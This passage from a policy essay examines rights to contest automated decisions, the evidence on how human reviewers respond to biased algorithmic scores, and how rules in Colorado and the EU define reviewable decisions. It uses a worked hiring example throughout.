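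Review is also useful for circumstances that nobody thought to include in the data. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what organisations can quantify and leave out the rest. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating, who can produce earlier drafts, handwritten notes or the document's version history. They prove that considering extra evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the decision-maker weighs all of it perfectly.

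Real reviewers fall well short of that condition, and Solove and Matsumi add that people often do badly when they review an algorithm's output. In Michigan, about 44% of fraud findings were false when staff worked with MiDAS, against 85% for the system alone. The comparison is rough because the staff may have handled different kinds of claims. If it holds, human involvement cut the share of false findings by about half, but a finding of fraud was still only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

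Huang and Grote suggest that evidence of a serious possibility of error should be enough to start a review, even if it would not be enough to overturn the decision. That seems right, because the person asking for the review rarely has the information that would prove the error.

Huang and Grote, Stewart, and Freiesleben and colleagues all propose letting people test the system a limited number of times. Number 437 could submit the same application with a different birth year and see whether the score changes. The company would not have to disclose its formula, and the limit would make the formula harder to reconstruct or game. Such a test can reveal discrimination against one person that group statistics miss, but not whether a prediction that uses only legitimate information is correct.

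### Is a right to contest worth having?

Legal scholars disagree about how much weight to put on individual challenges. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that the United States should give people a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to regulating systems in advance, which US proposals had concentrated on. The right would build on the US tradition of due process, the principle that people should get a fair procedure before or after an authority acts against them.

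They classify contestation rights in two ways. A right may consist of precise rules, such as a deadline for the answer, or of a general standard that leaves the details to the organisation. It may also guarantee only a procedure, or entitle people to a particular result. The GDPR's right to contest is a general standard, since the regulation provides no steps for the organisation to follow. US law on disputed credit card charges, another of their case studies, can sensibly promise a particular result because the cardholder either made the purchase or didn't.

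That comparison suggests that a right to contest is likely to be strong when the dispute concerns a fact, such as a wrong address or a fraud flag, because the person can demand a correction. If the dispute is over a prediction, such as number 437's score, often only a fair procedure can be guaranteed.

Huq is more sceptical. *A Right to a Human Decision* considers four possible grounds for such a right: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, their interest in individual treatment, and effects on society as a whole. Huq concludes that none justifies a general right, and proposes "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision" where machines are suitable. At a minimum, a well-calibrated system does not rely on flawed training data and meets its industry's usual performance standards. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes Huq's position as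 a call for better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams because of the pandemic and estimated 175,000 students' grades, partly from data about their schools. Huq argues in an essay for Psyche that families with more money and confidence are more likely to challenge a low grade, whether or not it is wrong. Suppose an algorithm gives 1,000 students grades, 100 of which are too low. Sixty students appeal, 20 with a wrong grade and 40 with a correct one. If the reviewers raise 15 of the 20 wrong grades and are persuaded to raise 20 of the 40 correct ones, they correct 15 errors and create 20 new ones. The number of wrong grades rises from 100 to 105, and most of the benefit goes to students who could argue well.

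The invented numbers depend on reviewers being easily persuaded. If they wrongly raised only five of the 40 grades, the total would fall to 90. But Huq's point about unequal access would still hold, because 80 of the 100 students with wrong grades never appealed.

Audits have the opposite weakness because they don't correct individual decisions. If a benefits system is wrong in only 1% of 40,000 claims, an auditor may well approve it, but 400 people will still have received a wrong decision. Catherine Taylor's background check might have come from a system with a respectable error rate. The industry's usual performance is also a low standard if the whole industry performs badly, and Huq leaves much of the detail for later work.

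Huq's argument is therefore most persuasive for predictions, while Kaminski and Urban's is most persuasive for facts. A company can act on both by letting number 437 correct the file and also testing its software for patterns.

### Evaluating the system and challenging it together

The two-group calculation is the simplest way to evaluate the whole system. An evaluator can also have people re-read a sample of rejections without the scores, or submit pairs of applications that differ in only one respect. Huang and Grote add that developers and the organisations using the software should have to prove that a model is reliable, because a layperson cannot be expected to do the statistics.

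Access to data is the main limit. Only the company or its vendor has all 1,000 results, and it can't compare groups without knowing who belongs to which. Many employers don't record applicants' ethnicity, and European law treats such data as sensitive. An evaluator who has the data can also mistake chance differences for real ones. If they compare 20 pairs of groups and investigate every gap larger than two standard errors, chance alone will produce about one false alarm.

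People can also challenge a system collectively. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for forms of a group right to contest AI systems. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about what they would need to contest a decision, and one of those needs was support for acting together. The 460 rejected women could jointly demand the pass rates, which would make far more sense than each of them asking for her own score to be reviewed.

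But the women don't know each other, and each knows only that she didn't get the job. A union or campaign group could act for them if the law gives it standing, meaning the right to bring a case. Under the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf, but each country decides whether such a body may act without authorisation. Dutch civil society groups were able to challenge the SyRI system as a whole. Elsewhere, a group might first have to find a person willing to be named.

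Couriers are better organised than job applicants, but their protection still has gaps. Wray urges governments to let labour inspectorates bring cases for whole groups of platform workers instead of one worker at a time. Under the Platform Work Directive, workers' representatives can use a data expert when a platform informs and consults them collectively. Wray wants to extend this help to the other rights concerning algorithms, since a courier asking for a review may also need help reading the data.

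A successful collective challenge may still not help the individual. Suppose an evaluation proves that the hiring software treated women unfairly. The company replaces the software, and the next group of applicants benefits. About 20 of the 460 women should have passed, but the company can't invite them to the next stage because the evaluation doesn't show which women they are.

The company could have recruiters re-read all 460 applications without the scores. At five minutes each, this would take about 38 hours, or one working week, so a company can at least use the pattern to decide where individual review is worth the time. Otherwise, the company could divide compensation among all 460 applicants, most of whom would have been rejected anyway. By then it will probably have filled the job.

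## Do human reviewers correct the scores they are shown?

Rules in Europe, Colorado and California all emphasize human reviewers who can disagree with the software. In the largest recent experiments on whether such reviewers catch its mistakes, biased recommendations changed who was chosen, even where reviewers rejected nearly half of the advice.

Reviewers can trust software too much, a tendency called automation bias. A recruiter might reject a strong application because the software scored it 41, or overlook a false qualification because the software raised no alert. Reviewers can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

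Many people accept some scores and correct others, depending on the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. The participants followed the algorithm more often when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

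### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 relied on an official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that the great majority of research did not support any of the three approaches, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

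In the field, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which put more people in detention. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output didn't reliably help, and in some studies they made people trust wrong advice more.

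Green's explanation is that an organisation usually buys software because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. A related problem arose in the Loomis case, where the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the risk score partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. Green objects that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use one.

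Green also argued that human oversight shifts blame onto the people who use a system. When Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed its users.

In one exception in Green's evidence, staff at a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored reports of neglect and abuse (described in Gupta 2020, *Research summary*). The staff also had the report itself, which may explain why they did better than people who have little besides the score.

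### Recruiters and lenders who rejected nearly half the advice

Few of the studies Green reviewed involved recruiters or lenders. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has since run a large experiment with both. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work, and played a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. The researchers used the results to train "generic" software, which could use gender and nationality, and "fair" software, which could not. The generic software favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

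Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with the fair software and some with the generic software. The researchers told those using the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

The professionals followed the fair software no more often than the generic one. Those who worked alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair software and turned into discrimination against women with the generic software. The generic software also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair software did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount in every group.

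Participants often went against the software's grades, so obedience does not explain these results. Even when the software gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. The researchers therefore concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

Advice can make reviewers' choices discriminatory even when they often reject it. Suppose reviewers choose 1,000 times between a man and an equally good woman, and the software always recommends the man. Reviewers who ignored the software would pick about 500 men. Reviewers who follow it 55% of the time pick 550 men and 450 women, so women are chosen 0.82 times as often as men. An auditor who saw only that these reviewers rejected the advice 450 times would probably call them independent.

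Adding up numbers is very different from doing a real job, and the participants saw a short table of characteristics instead of a real application. But they were professionals with money at stake, so this is better evidence about recruiters than most laboratory studies provide.

Thirteen of them also gave interviews. They tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of what was fair, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. They complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right.

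### Equally good candidates and a biased recommendation

In an American experiment, people followed the software much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people online to screen CVs for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper, and had usable data from 528. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Four candidates were about equally well-qualified men, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and was there to check that participants were paying attention.

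Participants had to choose three people, so those who avoided the unsuitable candidate always chose more from one group than the other. The table gives the results for the eight well-paid jobs.

| Recommendations from the simulated AI | How often the AI favoured white candidates | Probability that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
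| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly and resisted severe bias only a little. Their hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor quality changed their choices. When the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for a well-paid job, these people were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than they were without recommendations.

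Because the candidates were equally good, the experiment establishes that the software can determine which of several similar applicants people choose, but not that people would pass over a better applicant because the software told them to. A reviewer could defend each of these choices individually. The discrimination appears only in the pattern of choices, as with the applicants who had qualified abroad.

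This may also explain much of the difference between the two experiments. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed in age, education and income, so they had reasons of their own to prefer one. The Americans had little besides the recommendation to distinguish the four qualified candidates. This explanation is a guess, because the experiments also differed in who took part, how they were paid and how much time they had.

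If it is right, the hiring company's recruiter is in a position closer to the American one. The 100 applicants the recruiter reviews have all passed the same cut-off, and many will be hard to tell apart.

### Does it help to warn people?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people who oversee those systems to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that this duty falls on the company that builds the software, while some causes of the bias, such as how work is organised and what motivates staff, lie with the company that uses it.

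The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up. The European professionals also received a warning, but the bias still affected their choices. Perhaps a warning works better when the reviewer can check the advice against something, as a doctor can by looking again at the patient's symptoms. A recruiter who knows that software favours men still can't tell which man's grade is too high.

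Wilson and colleagues also tried a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. Participants who took it before screening CVs were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

### Judging before seeing the score

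Another remedy is to have the reviewer reach a verdict before seeing the score. Green thought this promising, and it had improved accuracy in earlier experiments. Agudo and colleagues tested it in two experiments, with 150 and 260 participants.

Participants read witness statements about a crime and judged whether the defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. They also received an assessment from what they believed was an AI system. In the first experiment, each participant judged three cases, and the AI contradicted the statements in one of them. Half the participants judged the case first and then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment, and the other half did the reverse.

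| Case where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgement | 49 of 74 (66%) | 28 of 76 (37%) |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's assessment | 32 of 74 (43%) | 26 of 76 (34%) |

People who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were far more accurate at first, but they lost much of that gain once they saw it. At least 17 of the 49 who had been right gave up the correct answer. The remaining difference between the groups, 43% against 34%, could be due to chance.

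The second experiment used nine cases and clearer statements, and the result was much the same. People who judged first were again more accurate at that point. But when they dealt with the AI's assessments, 31% of them got all three misleading cases right, compared with 30% of the other group.

Few people accepted the wrong assessment unchanged, only 25 of the 150 in the first experiment. Many of the others corrected it only partway, for example to "medium" when the statements clearly pointed to innocence. Counting how often people agreed with the software would not have shown this, because a reviewer can reject a wrong score and still choose one too close to it.

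When the AI was right, seeing its output first seemed to help participants in the first experiment, but there was no significant difference in the second. The participants were members of the public, not judges, though Agudo and colleagues cite earlier research that found little difference between the two groups.

A verdict recorded before the score appears is therefore useful mainly if it affects the final decision. Colorado's stricter draft would have accepted such a record as evidence of independent judgement, and the experiments suggest that it is good evidence that the first verdict was independent. It is weaker evidence about the final verdict if the recruiter can still change the first one after seeing the score.

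### What a low override rate means

Outside the laboratory, people usually cite the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change. Officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, which rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time. Yet only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high risk went on to reoffend.

These figures are weaker evidence of poor review than they seem, because the 3.2% covers all the ratings and the 18% only the high ones. Prisoners rated high may still be more likely to reoffend than the average prisoner, even if only 18% do, and an official who knows that 82 out of 100 won't reoffend doesn't know which 82. A better reason to doubt the review is that an official who changes a rating needs a second person to validate the change, so confirming the rating is less work.

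Poland's former system for profiling unemployed people is a clearer case. From 2014, job centres used software to sort people into profiles that determined what help they could get. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the law gave them no right to challenge the result or demand human intervention. The caseworker was therefore the main safeguard.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study how the caseworkers used this power. The caseworkers were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. Good scores can't explain their reluctance, because Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, found that the tool failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their assumptions instead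 of to the results.

Some of the caseworkers worked around the system without openly correcting it. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an earlier article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how much personal judgement staff needed just to operate the tool. A caseworker who expected a bad result could, for example, have recorded somebody's answers generously. The software would then have produced a better profile, and no override would have appeared in the statistics.

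A low override rate can therefore mean that the score is good, that the reviewer is passive, or that people correct the result elsewhere. A high rate is no more reassuring. The table compares three invented reviewers who each check 1,000 scores.

| | Wrong scores before review | Scores overridden | Wrong scores corrected | Correct scores spoiled | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
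| Good software, careful reviewer | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor software, passive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Good software, reviewer who overrides at random | 20 | 200 | 4 | 196 | 212 |

The first two reviewers have the same 2% override rate but very different results. The third overrides ten times as often and leaves more wrong results than the software would have produced alone. *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (Veale, Binns and Van Kleek, 2018) describes the difficulty this creates for Article 22. If a system outperforms people, routinely disagreeing with it is arbitrary at best and harmful at worst, so reviewers can hardly prove their involvement by disagreeing.

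An organisation can tell these cases apart by planting invented files, as well as by having a sample re-read without the scores. The hiring company could add ten invented applications that plainly meet every requirement, each with a low score and a recommendation to reject. A reviewer who catches nine in ten such errors would overturn about nine of the recommendations, and one who catches one in ten would overturn about one. The test would not harm any real applicant, although reviewers might learn to recognise the invented applications.

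Planted cases work only where the right answer is clear. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias is hard to prove when nobody knows what the correct decision would have been, as is usual with predictions about job performance. Even then, the direction of the overrides can show whether reviewers are adding a bias of their own. Recruiters might overrule low scores mostly for applicants who resemble themselves, for example, or judges might override mostly towards detention.

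### How to organise the review

The hiring company's recruiter now reads 100 applications with the scores in view. Agudo and colleagues recommend that a person judge first and then use the AI for a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling disagreements. If the recruiter and the software disagreed about 20 of the 100, a colleague who knew neither verdict could read those in 1 hour 40 minutes. Because the colleague would settle the disagreements, the recruiter could not give up a correct verdict after seeing the software's. This design seems the most sensible on present evidence, but it is still untested because the experiments by Agudo and colleagues did not include a third person.

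It would also do little about the ties in the American experiment. If two applicants are equally good, a recruiter working without the scores will choose between them on other grounds, and human preferences may be biased too, so the company would still have to compare results across groups.

Time probably matters, but none of these experiments varied it, so they don't show how much. Wilson and colleagues allowed four minutes for five CVs, less than a minute each, to match real screening. Their results may therefore exaggerate what would happen at five minutes per application.

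Reviewers also need information that the software lacks. A recruiter who has spoken to a former employer has a reason to disagree with a score, while one who sees the same data as the software can only weigh it differently. The full report on the European experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and guidance on when to override. The company could give its recruiter the results of the blind re-reading every few months.

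The last condition is that disagreeing should take no more work than agreeing. Many organisations require a written reason for an override but not for a confirmation. If a reason takes ten minutes to write, overriding 90 scores takes the recruiter 15 hours longer than confirming them. Written reasons can expose biased overrides, but the company could ask for them on a random sample of both overrides and confirmations.

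These are decisions for managers more than for individual reviewers. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, groups the influences on caseworkers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, and notes that earlier research had concentrated on people's mental limitations. Training caseworkers would address only some of these influences.

### People who are no longer on the list

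In all these experiments, participants could still choose the people whom the software had marked down. In the American study, candidates without a recommendation appeared on the same screen as the others. The hiring company's recruiter never sees the 900 applicants below the cut-off, so better judgment or more time would not help the recruiter select any of them.

Suppose careful readers would consider 60 of the 1,000 applicants suitable, and 40 of these passed the cut-off. Even a perfect review of the 100 who passed would find only those 40, or two-thirds of the suitable applicants. Better training, a different order of steps and more time per application can all help the recruiter find more of the 40, but not the 20 who missed the cut-off.

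The company can estimate how many it has lost by having someone read a random sample of the 900. A sample of 90 takes seven and a half hours to read and would contain two of the 20 on average. It has about a one in eight chance of containing none, so finding none would not prove that the cut-off is harmless. Reading the applications just below the cut-off may find more suitable people for the same effort, but it would miss anyone the software had badly misjudged.

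If the random sample turns up two suitable applicants, the company can invite them. It would then have reason to believe that about 18 more are among the 810 unopened applications, and finding them would take another 67.5 hours.

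## Should intermediate scores and recommendations be subject to human review?

A right to human review would have to cover the cut-off to help the suitable applicants whose files the hiring company never opened. If it also covered the scores on the recruiter's screen, it could help the 90 people the recruiter passed over.

Lawmakers could treat every output that influences the result as a decision, treat the whole process from score to hire as one decision, require review only of outcomes that software reaches alone, or drop individual review and make the company test its system instead.

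| Rule | Who could ask for review | When | Most reviews possible | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every influential output is a decision | All 1,000 about their scores, 900 about the cut-off, 90 about the shortlist | At each step | 1,990 | Call the output trivial, or a mere summary |
| The whole process is one decision | All 999 who didn't get the job, or nobody if one human step exempts the process | After the hire | 999 or none | Put a person at the last step |
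| Only fully automated outcomes count | The 900 below the cut-off | After the cut-off | 900 | Have somebody click to confirm each rejection |
| Duties on the system replace review | Nobody | Never | None | Test very little and publish nothing |

Few people would request a review. At the earlier rate of 20 in 900, and at 20 minutes per review, allowing requests for every output would mean about 44 reviews and 15 hours of work. Allowing them only for automated rejections would mean 20 reviews and less than seven hours.

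### Covering every output that matters

The legal case for this approach is Davis and Schwemer's broad reading of "decision". To support this reading, they cite an article co-written by the president of the EU's Court of Justice, which argues that the court should fill gaps in EU law where leaving them open would defeat the law's purpose.

*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), a joint submission to the Colorado Department of Law by the US campaign groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay, makes a similar argument. It argues that a human "rubber stamp" at the end should not exempt a decision, and that using a chatbot such as ChatGPT to score people should be treated like any other scoring.

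The rubber-stamp argument is convincing for the 900 applicants whose files nobody opened. It applies less well to the 90, because the recruiter read their applications. Covering them would be justified only if a score can sway even a careful reader, as the experiments on biased recommendations suggest.

The three groups would also let the affected person decide whether an outcome was adverse. This would help an applicant whom software assigned to the junior job instead of the senior one. But a company can't know in advance who will feel badly treated, so it wouldn't know whom to notify.

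Industry groups object mainly to the number of appeals. CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) calls appeals in the middle of a process "operationally infeasible" and proposes that review rights begin only when a decision has a recognisable impact on the person. That is reasonable for a score by itself, since an applicant who has only been scored has not lost anything yet.

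But a rule can cover influential outputs without allowing appeals halfway through. Applicants would ask for a review only after being rejected, and the review would go back to the score. If the manager never sees the scores, this leaves 990 possible reviews (900 after the cut-off and 90 after the shortlist) instead of 1,990. Colorado's Act works much like this, because people can ask for review only after an adverse outcome.

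CCIA also asks when the company's 30 days for sending an explanation should start if software calculates a score on day 1 and the employer acts on it on day 30. For the 900 applicants, the 30 days should start on the day the cut-off removes them. If the company could wait until it had filled the job, the applicants would learn of the rejection too late for a review to help.

A company could still avoid this rule by arguing that its software made little difference. One of the indicators CCIA proposes is whether removing the output would leave the result unchanged in the substantial majority of cases. Suppose that without the scores the recruiter would have shortlisted ten completely different people. Ten applicants would gain a place and ten would lose one, but the other 980 would fail either way, so the result is unchanged for 98% of applicants even though the software determined the entire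 shortlist. A better test would be how many of the ten people on the shortlist would still be there without the scores, which in this example is none.

Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) expects most outputs to affect decisions, because otherwise companies would have no reason to use the tool. This is usually right, but a company might use scores only to catch strong applications that the recruiter had overlooked. The software would then change only a few results, all in the applicant's favour.

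### One process, one decision

Treating the whole process as one decision is simpler for everyone. Each person gets one notice and can ask for one review, and the reviewer can look at every step.

How much protection this gives depends on which decisions the law covers. If it covers only solely automated decisions, the manager's ten interviews exempt the software's earlier steps, and the 900 have no right to review. If it covers any process that software influenced, all 999 can ask for review.

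Even then, they can ask only after the company has hired somebody. EPIC, CFA and Fairplay raise the same problem with Colorado's 60-day period for correcting violations, arguing that by the time a company corrects its mistake, somebody else probably has the job or the flat. A review at the end of the process can also come too late.

Late review works better in lending, where helping one borrower doesn't displace another. In its submission *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), AFSA, an association of consumer lenders, asks what should happen if a review finds, after a purchase has gone through, that the shopper deserved a better credit offer. The lender could usually refund the difference in interest. A shopper who was refused credit and left without the goods is harder to compensate.

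### Only what software decides alone

Business groups in Colorado mostly want a rule close to this one. Crenshaw argued in October that presuming a score influenced an outcome whenever the two agree confuses correlation with causation. The presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the tool, which happens more often when the tool is accurate.

This is true, but the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the company has the records. Crenshaw also feared that companies would lose their incentive to have people review cases. Under the adopted rules, they still have a reason to do so, because an independent review can rebut the presumption.

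SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), from the trade association for US securities firms, asks Colorado to exempt software that selects cases for human review. Whether this is sensible depends on what happens to the cases it doesn't select. If a bank's software picks 100 of 10,000 payments for a person to check and lets the rest through, the customers whose payments it doesn't pick lose nothing. The hiring company's software picks 100 of 1,000 applications for a person to read, and the company rejects the rest. An exemption that covered both would also exempt the cut-off that determines which applicants are rejected without a person reading their applications.

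SIFMA also wanted businesses to be able to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job applications, if their notices stated which criteria led to the rejection. The notice would be enough for some people. For example, an applicant who learns that the company has no forklift licence on file can send one, if the company will look at it. But someone told only that they scored 41 and needed 60 can't do anything without a review.

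AFSA asked Colorado to treat documented, consistently applied rules as factors independent of the software. Crenshaw reports that the October draft accepted consistently applied hard cut-offs as evidence against the presumption. This makes sense if the cut-off applies to a fact, such as a bankruptcy or a missing degree. But AFSA's examples include a minimum credit score, which is the output of a model. On that reasoning, the hiring company could claim that its 60-point rule rejected the 900 and that the software only supplied a number, and OQ's lender could have argued the same.

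The company could also abolish the cut-off and give a ranked list of all 1,000 applicants to the recruiter, who could stop reading after 100. The software would no longer reject anyone, but the same 900 files would go unread. The ICO's approach of looking at each candidate separately deals with this, provided somebody checks which files the recruiter opened.

At the October hearing, EPIC was still concerned that many of the draft rules would let companies avoid responsibility, while the industry groups thought the draft was too strict. The choice of trigger matters to both because it determines whether a company has any duties.

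### Testing the system instead

AFSA makes a good argument for relying on the system as a whole. A lender can test a model for unequal effects and apply it the same way to similar applicants. A reviewer who overrides the model brings in personal discretion, a well-known source of unequal treatment in lending. The experiments in which reviewers added their own biases support this concern.

But a model can be consistently wrong, for instance about foreign diplomas, so its consistency is useful only if somebody has tested it properly. AFSA also wants developers to be able to summarise their tests without disclosing complete results. If tests are to replace individual review, somebody outside the company has to see the complete results. A regulator could review them in confidence to protect trade secrets.

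AFSA wants a monitored model, together with a process for asking the lender to reconsider, to satisfy the law. People could still challenge individual decisions, which provides a way to correct individual mistakes that testing alone lacks.

By contrast, Colorado's 2026 Act dropped the risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care that its 2024 law would have required, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026). The Act does set out how courts should divide fault between a tool's developer and its user in discrimination lawsuits, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026). This gives companies a reason to test their software, but the rule applies only if someone suspects discrimination and sues.

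EPIC, CFA and Fairplay want Colorado to require risk assessments before companies use such software, in addition to individual rights. The combination makes sense for the hiring company, since an assessment could have found the weak foreign-diploma scores before anybody applied.

### Cost, delay and trivial tools

AFSA gives the most specific cost estimate. One of its members expected to spend over $200,000 and four to six months preparing for the rules in one narrow area of employment with ten to fifteen covered decisions a year. That is about $13,000 to $20,000 per decision in the first year.

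Most of this is a one-off cost, so over five years it would be roughly $2,700 to $4,000 per decision. The estimate also doesn't separate human review from notices, record-keeping and other duties, so it is weak evidence of what review costs. A company with fifteen such decisions a year could also make them without the software. But Crenshaw is right that the Department should have published its own estimate, since the only figures come from companies that oppose the rules.

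In its September letter *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber warned that small businesses might give up AI tools because large ones can absorb the cost more easily. Fixed costs do weigh more on small firms. A vendor could reduce them by writing the notices for all its clients, and the cost of the reviews depends on how many people request them.

The letter also objected that suspending adverse outcomes during a review, as the August draft required, could delay hiring. Crenshaw added that an applicant could restart the process repeatedly by sending new documents. Three rounds of 45 days would take four and a half months. The law could allow one review for each outcome, and another only if the applicant has evidence they couldn't have sent earlier.

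Delay is easiest to avoid at the cut-off. The hiring company could give rejected applicants a week to object before the recruiter starts reading. If 20 objected, the recruiter would read 120 applications instead of 100, which would take another 1 hour 40 minutes.

Another objection is that a broad rule would cover trivial software. CCIA worries that it would cover a tool that forecasts a shift will need 40 workers, because the forecast limits how many people a manager can schedule. Excluding such a tool is sensible, since the forecast isn't about any particular person and an individual would have nothing to contest. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded narrow procedural tasks that don't predict anything about a person.

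AFSA raises a closer case, software that rejects incomplete applications. Usually the application really is incomplete, but the software can also reject a valid foreign phone number or a one-word name. Telling applicants what is missing and letting them supply it would solve most of these problems with less work than a review.

Shift assignments are a harder case. CCIA argues that notices about every schedule change would take staff time away from people who had lost a job or been refused one. Colorado excludes routine operational decisions, as Mondaq notes, but a cut from 30 hours a week to six is more than a routine change. A rule could count hours lost over a month, so that a single swapped shift would not require a notice.

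AFSA also questions a hiring example in the August draft in which two people had already considered an applicant alongside the score. A third reviewer would add very little if all three saw the same information, but one who hadn't seen the score could add an independent opinion. The rule should therefore focus more on what the reviewer sees than on how many people take part.

### Would companies give up accurate software?

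AFSA predicts that lenders would use fewer models if using one created extra duties. It says lenders typically use models to send fewer overdue accounts to debt collectors, so a rule covering those referrals would encourage lenders to refer every overdue account.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 overdue accounts and its model selects 300 for collection. If the Act covers the model, the lender must send 300 notices and perhaps conduct a few reviews. If the lender drops the model and refers all 1,000 accounts, it owes no notices under the Act, but debt collectors pursue 700 more people. Any rule that applies only when a company uses software can have this effect.

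But the lender has its own reason to use the model, because collecting debts costs money and annoys customers. It would drop the model only if the notices and reviews cost more than the model saves. The Department was not persuaded, and the rules it adopted in November cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A law could avoid the problem by requiring reasons for every referral, whether or not the lender used a model.

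AFSA extends the argument to automatic credit limit increases, which benefit customers. A customer who gets an increase has no adverse outcome to contest, so Colorado's review right shouldn't discourage lenders from offering one. Customers the software passes over might have a claim, but the rule could reasonably exclude those who never applied.

### Who answers for the score?

If a vendor scores the applicants and the employer rejects them, both could have duties. Legal 500 reports that witnesses at the October hearing asked how to divide responsibility when one company needs information that another holds. AFSA and SIFMA want one accountable company for each decision, so that people don't receive several inconsistent notices. The October draft largely does this, since whoever makes the decision keeps the duties even if another company runs the software.

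This is better for applicants, who know where they applied but have probably never heard of the vendor. But unlike the SCHUFA ruling, it leaves the duties with a company that may not be able to explain the score.

SIFMA would require vendors to supply explanations and records to the employer, which would close most of this gap. AFSA would also let the employer reasonably rely on the vendor's documentation. But if that documentation were wrong, the applicant would receive a wrong explanation and the employer would not have broken the law. It would be safer to hold the employer responsible to the applicant no matter who made the mistake, and let the two companies settle the cost between them.

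An accountable employer also can't correct the score for other employers. If 50 employers use the vendor's scores and one finds that applicant 437's dates are wrong, the other 49 will still see 41 points unless the correction reaches the vendor.

### When an AI agent takes the steps

An AI agent is software that receives a goal, such as filling a vacancy, and chooses its own steps to reach it. The hiring company could use an agent for all the work up to the shortlist. The agent would search for candidates, ask applicants follow-up questions, decide how long to wait for answers and summarise each file for the recruiter.

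Suppose the agent takes 30 steps for each of the 1,000 applicants, and six of those steps affect the applicant's chances. If each of the six counts as a separate decision, the company has made 6,000 decisions, and reviewing them all at 20 minutes each would take 2,000 hours. Few applicants would ask for a review, but those who did would have to work out which of the six steps had harmed them.

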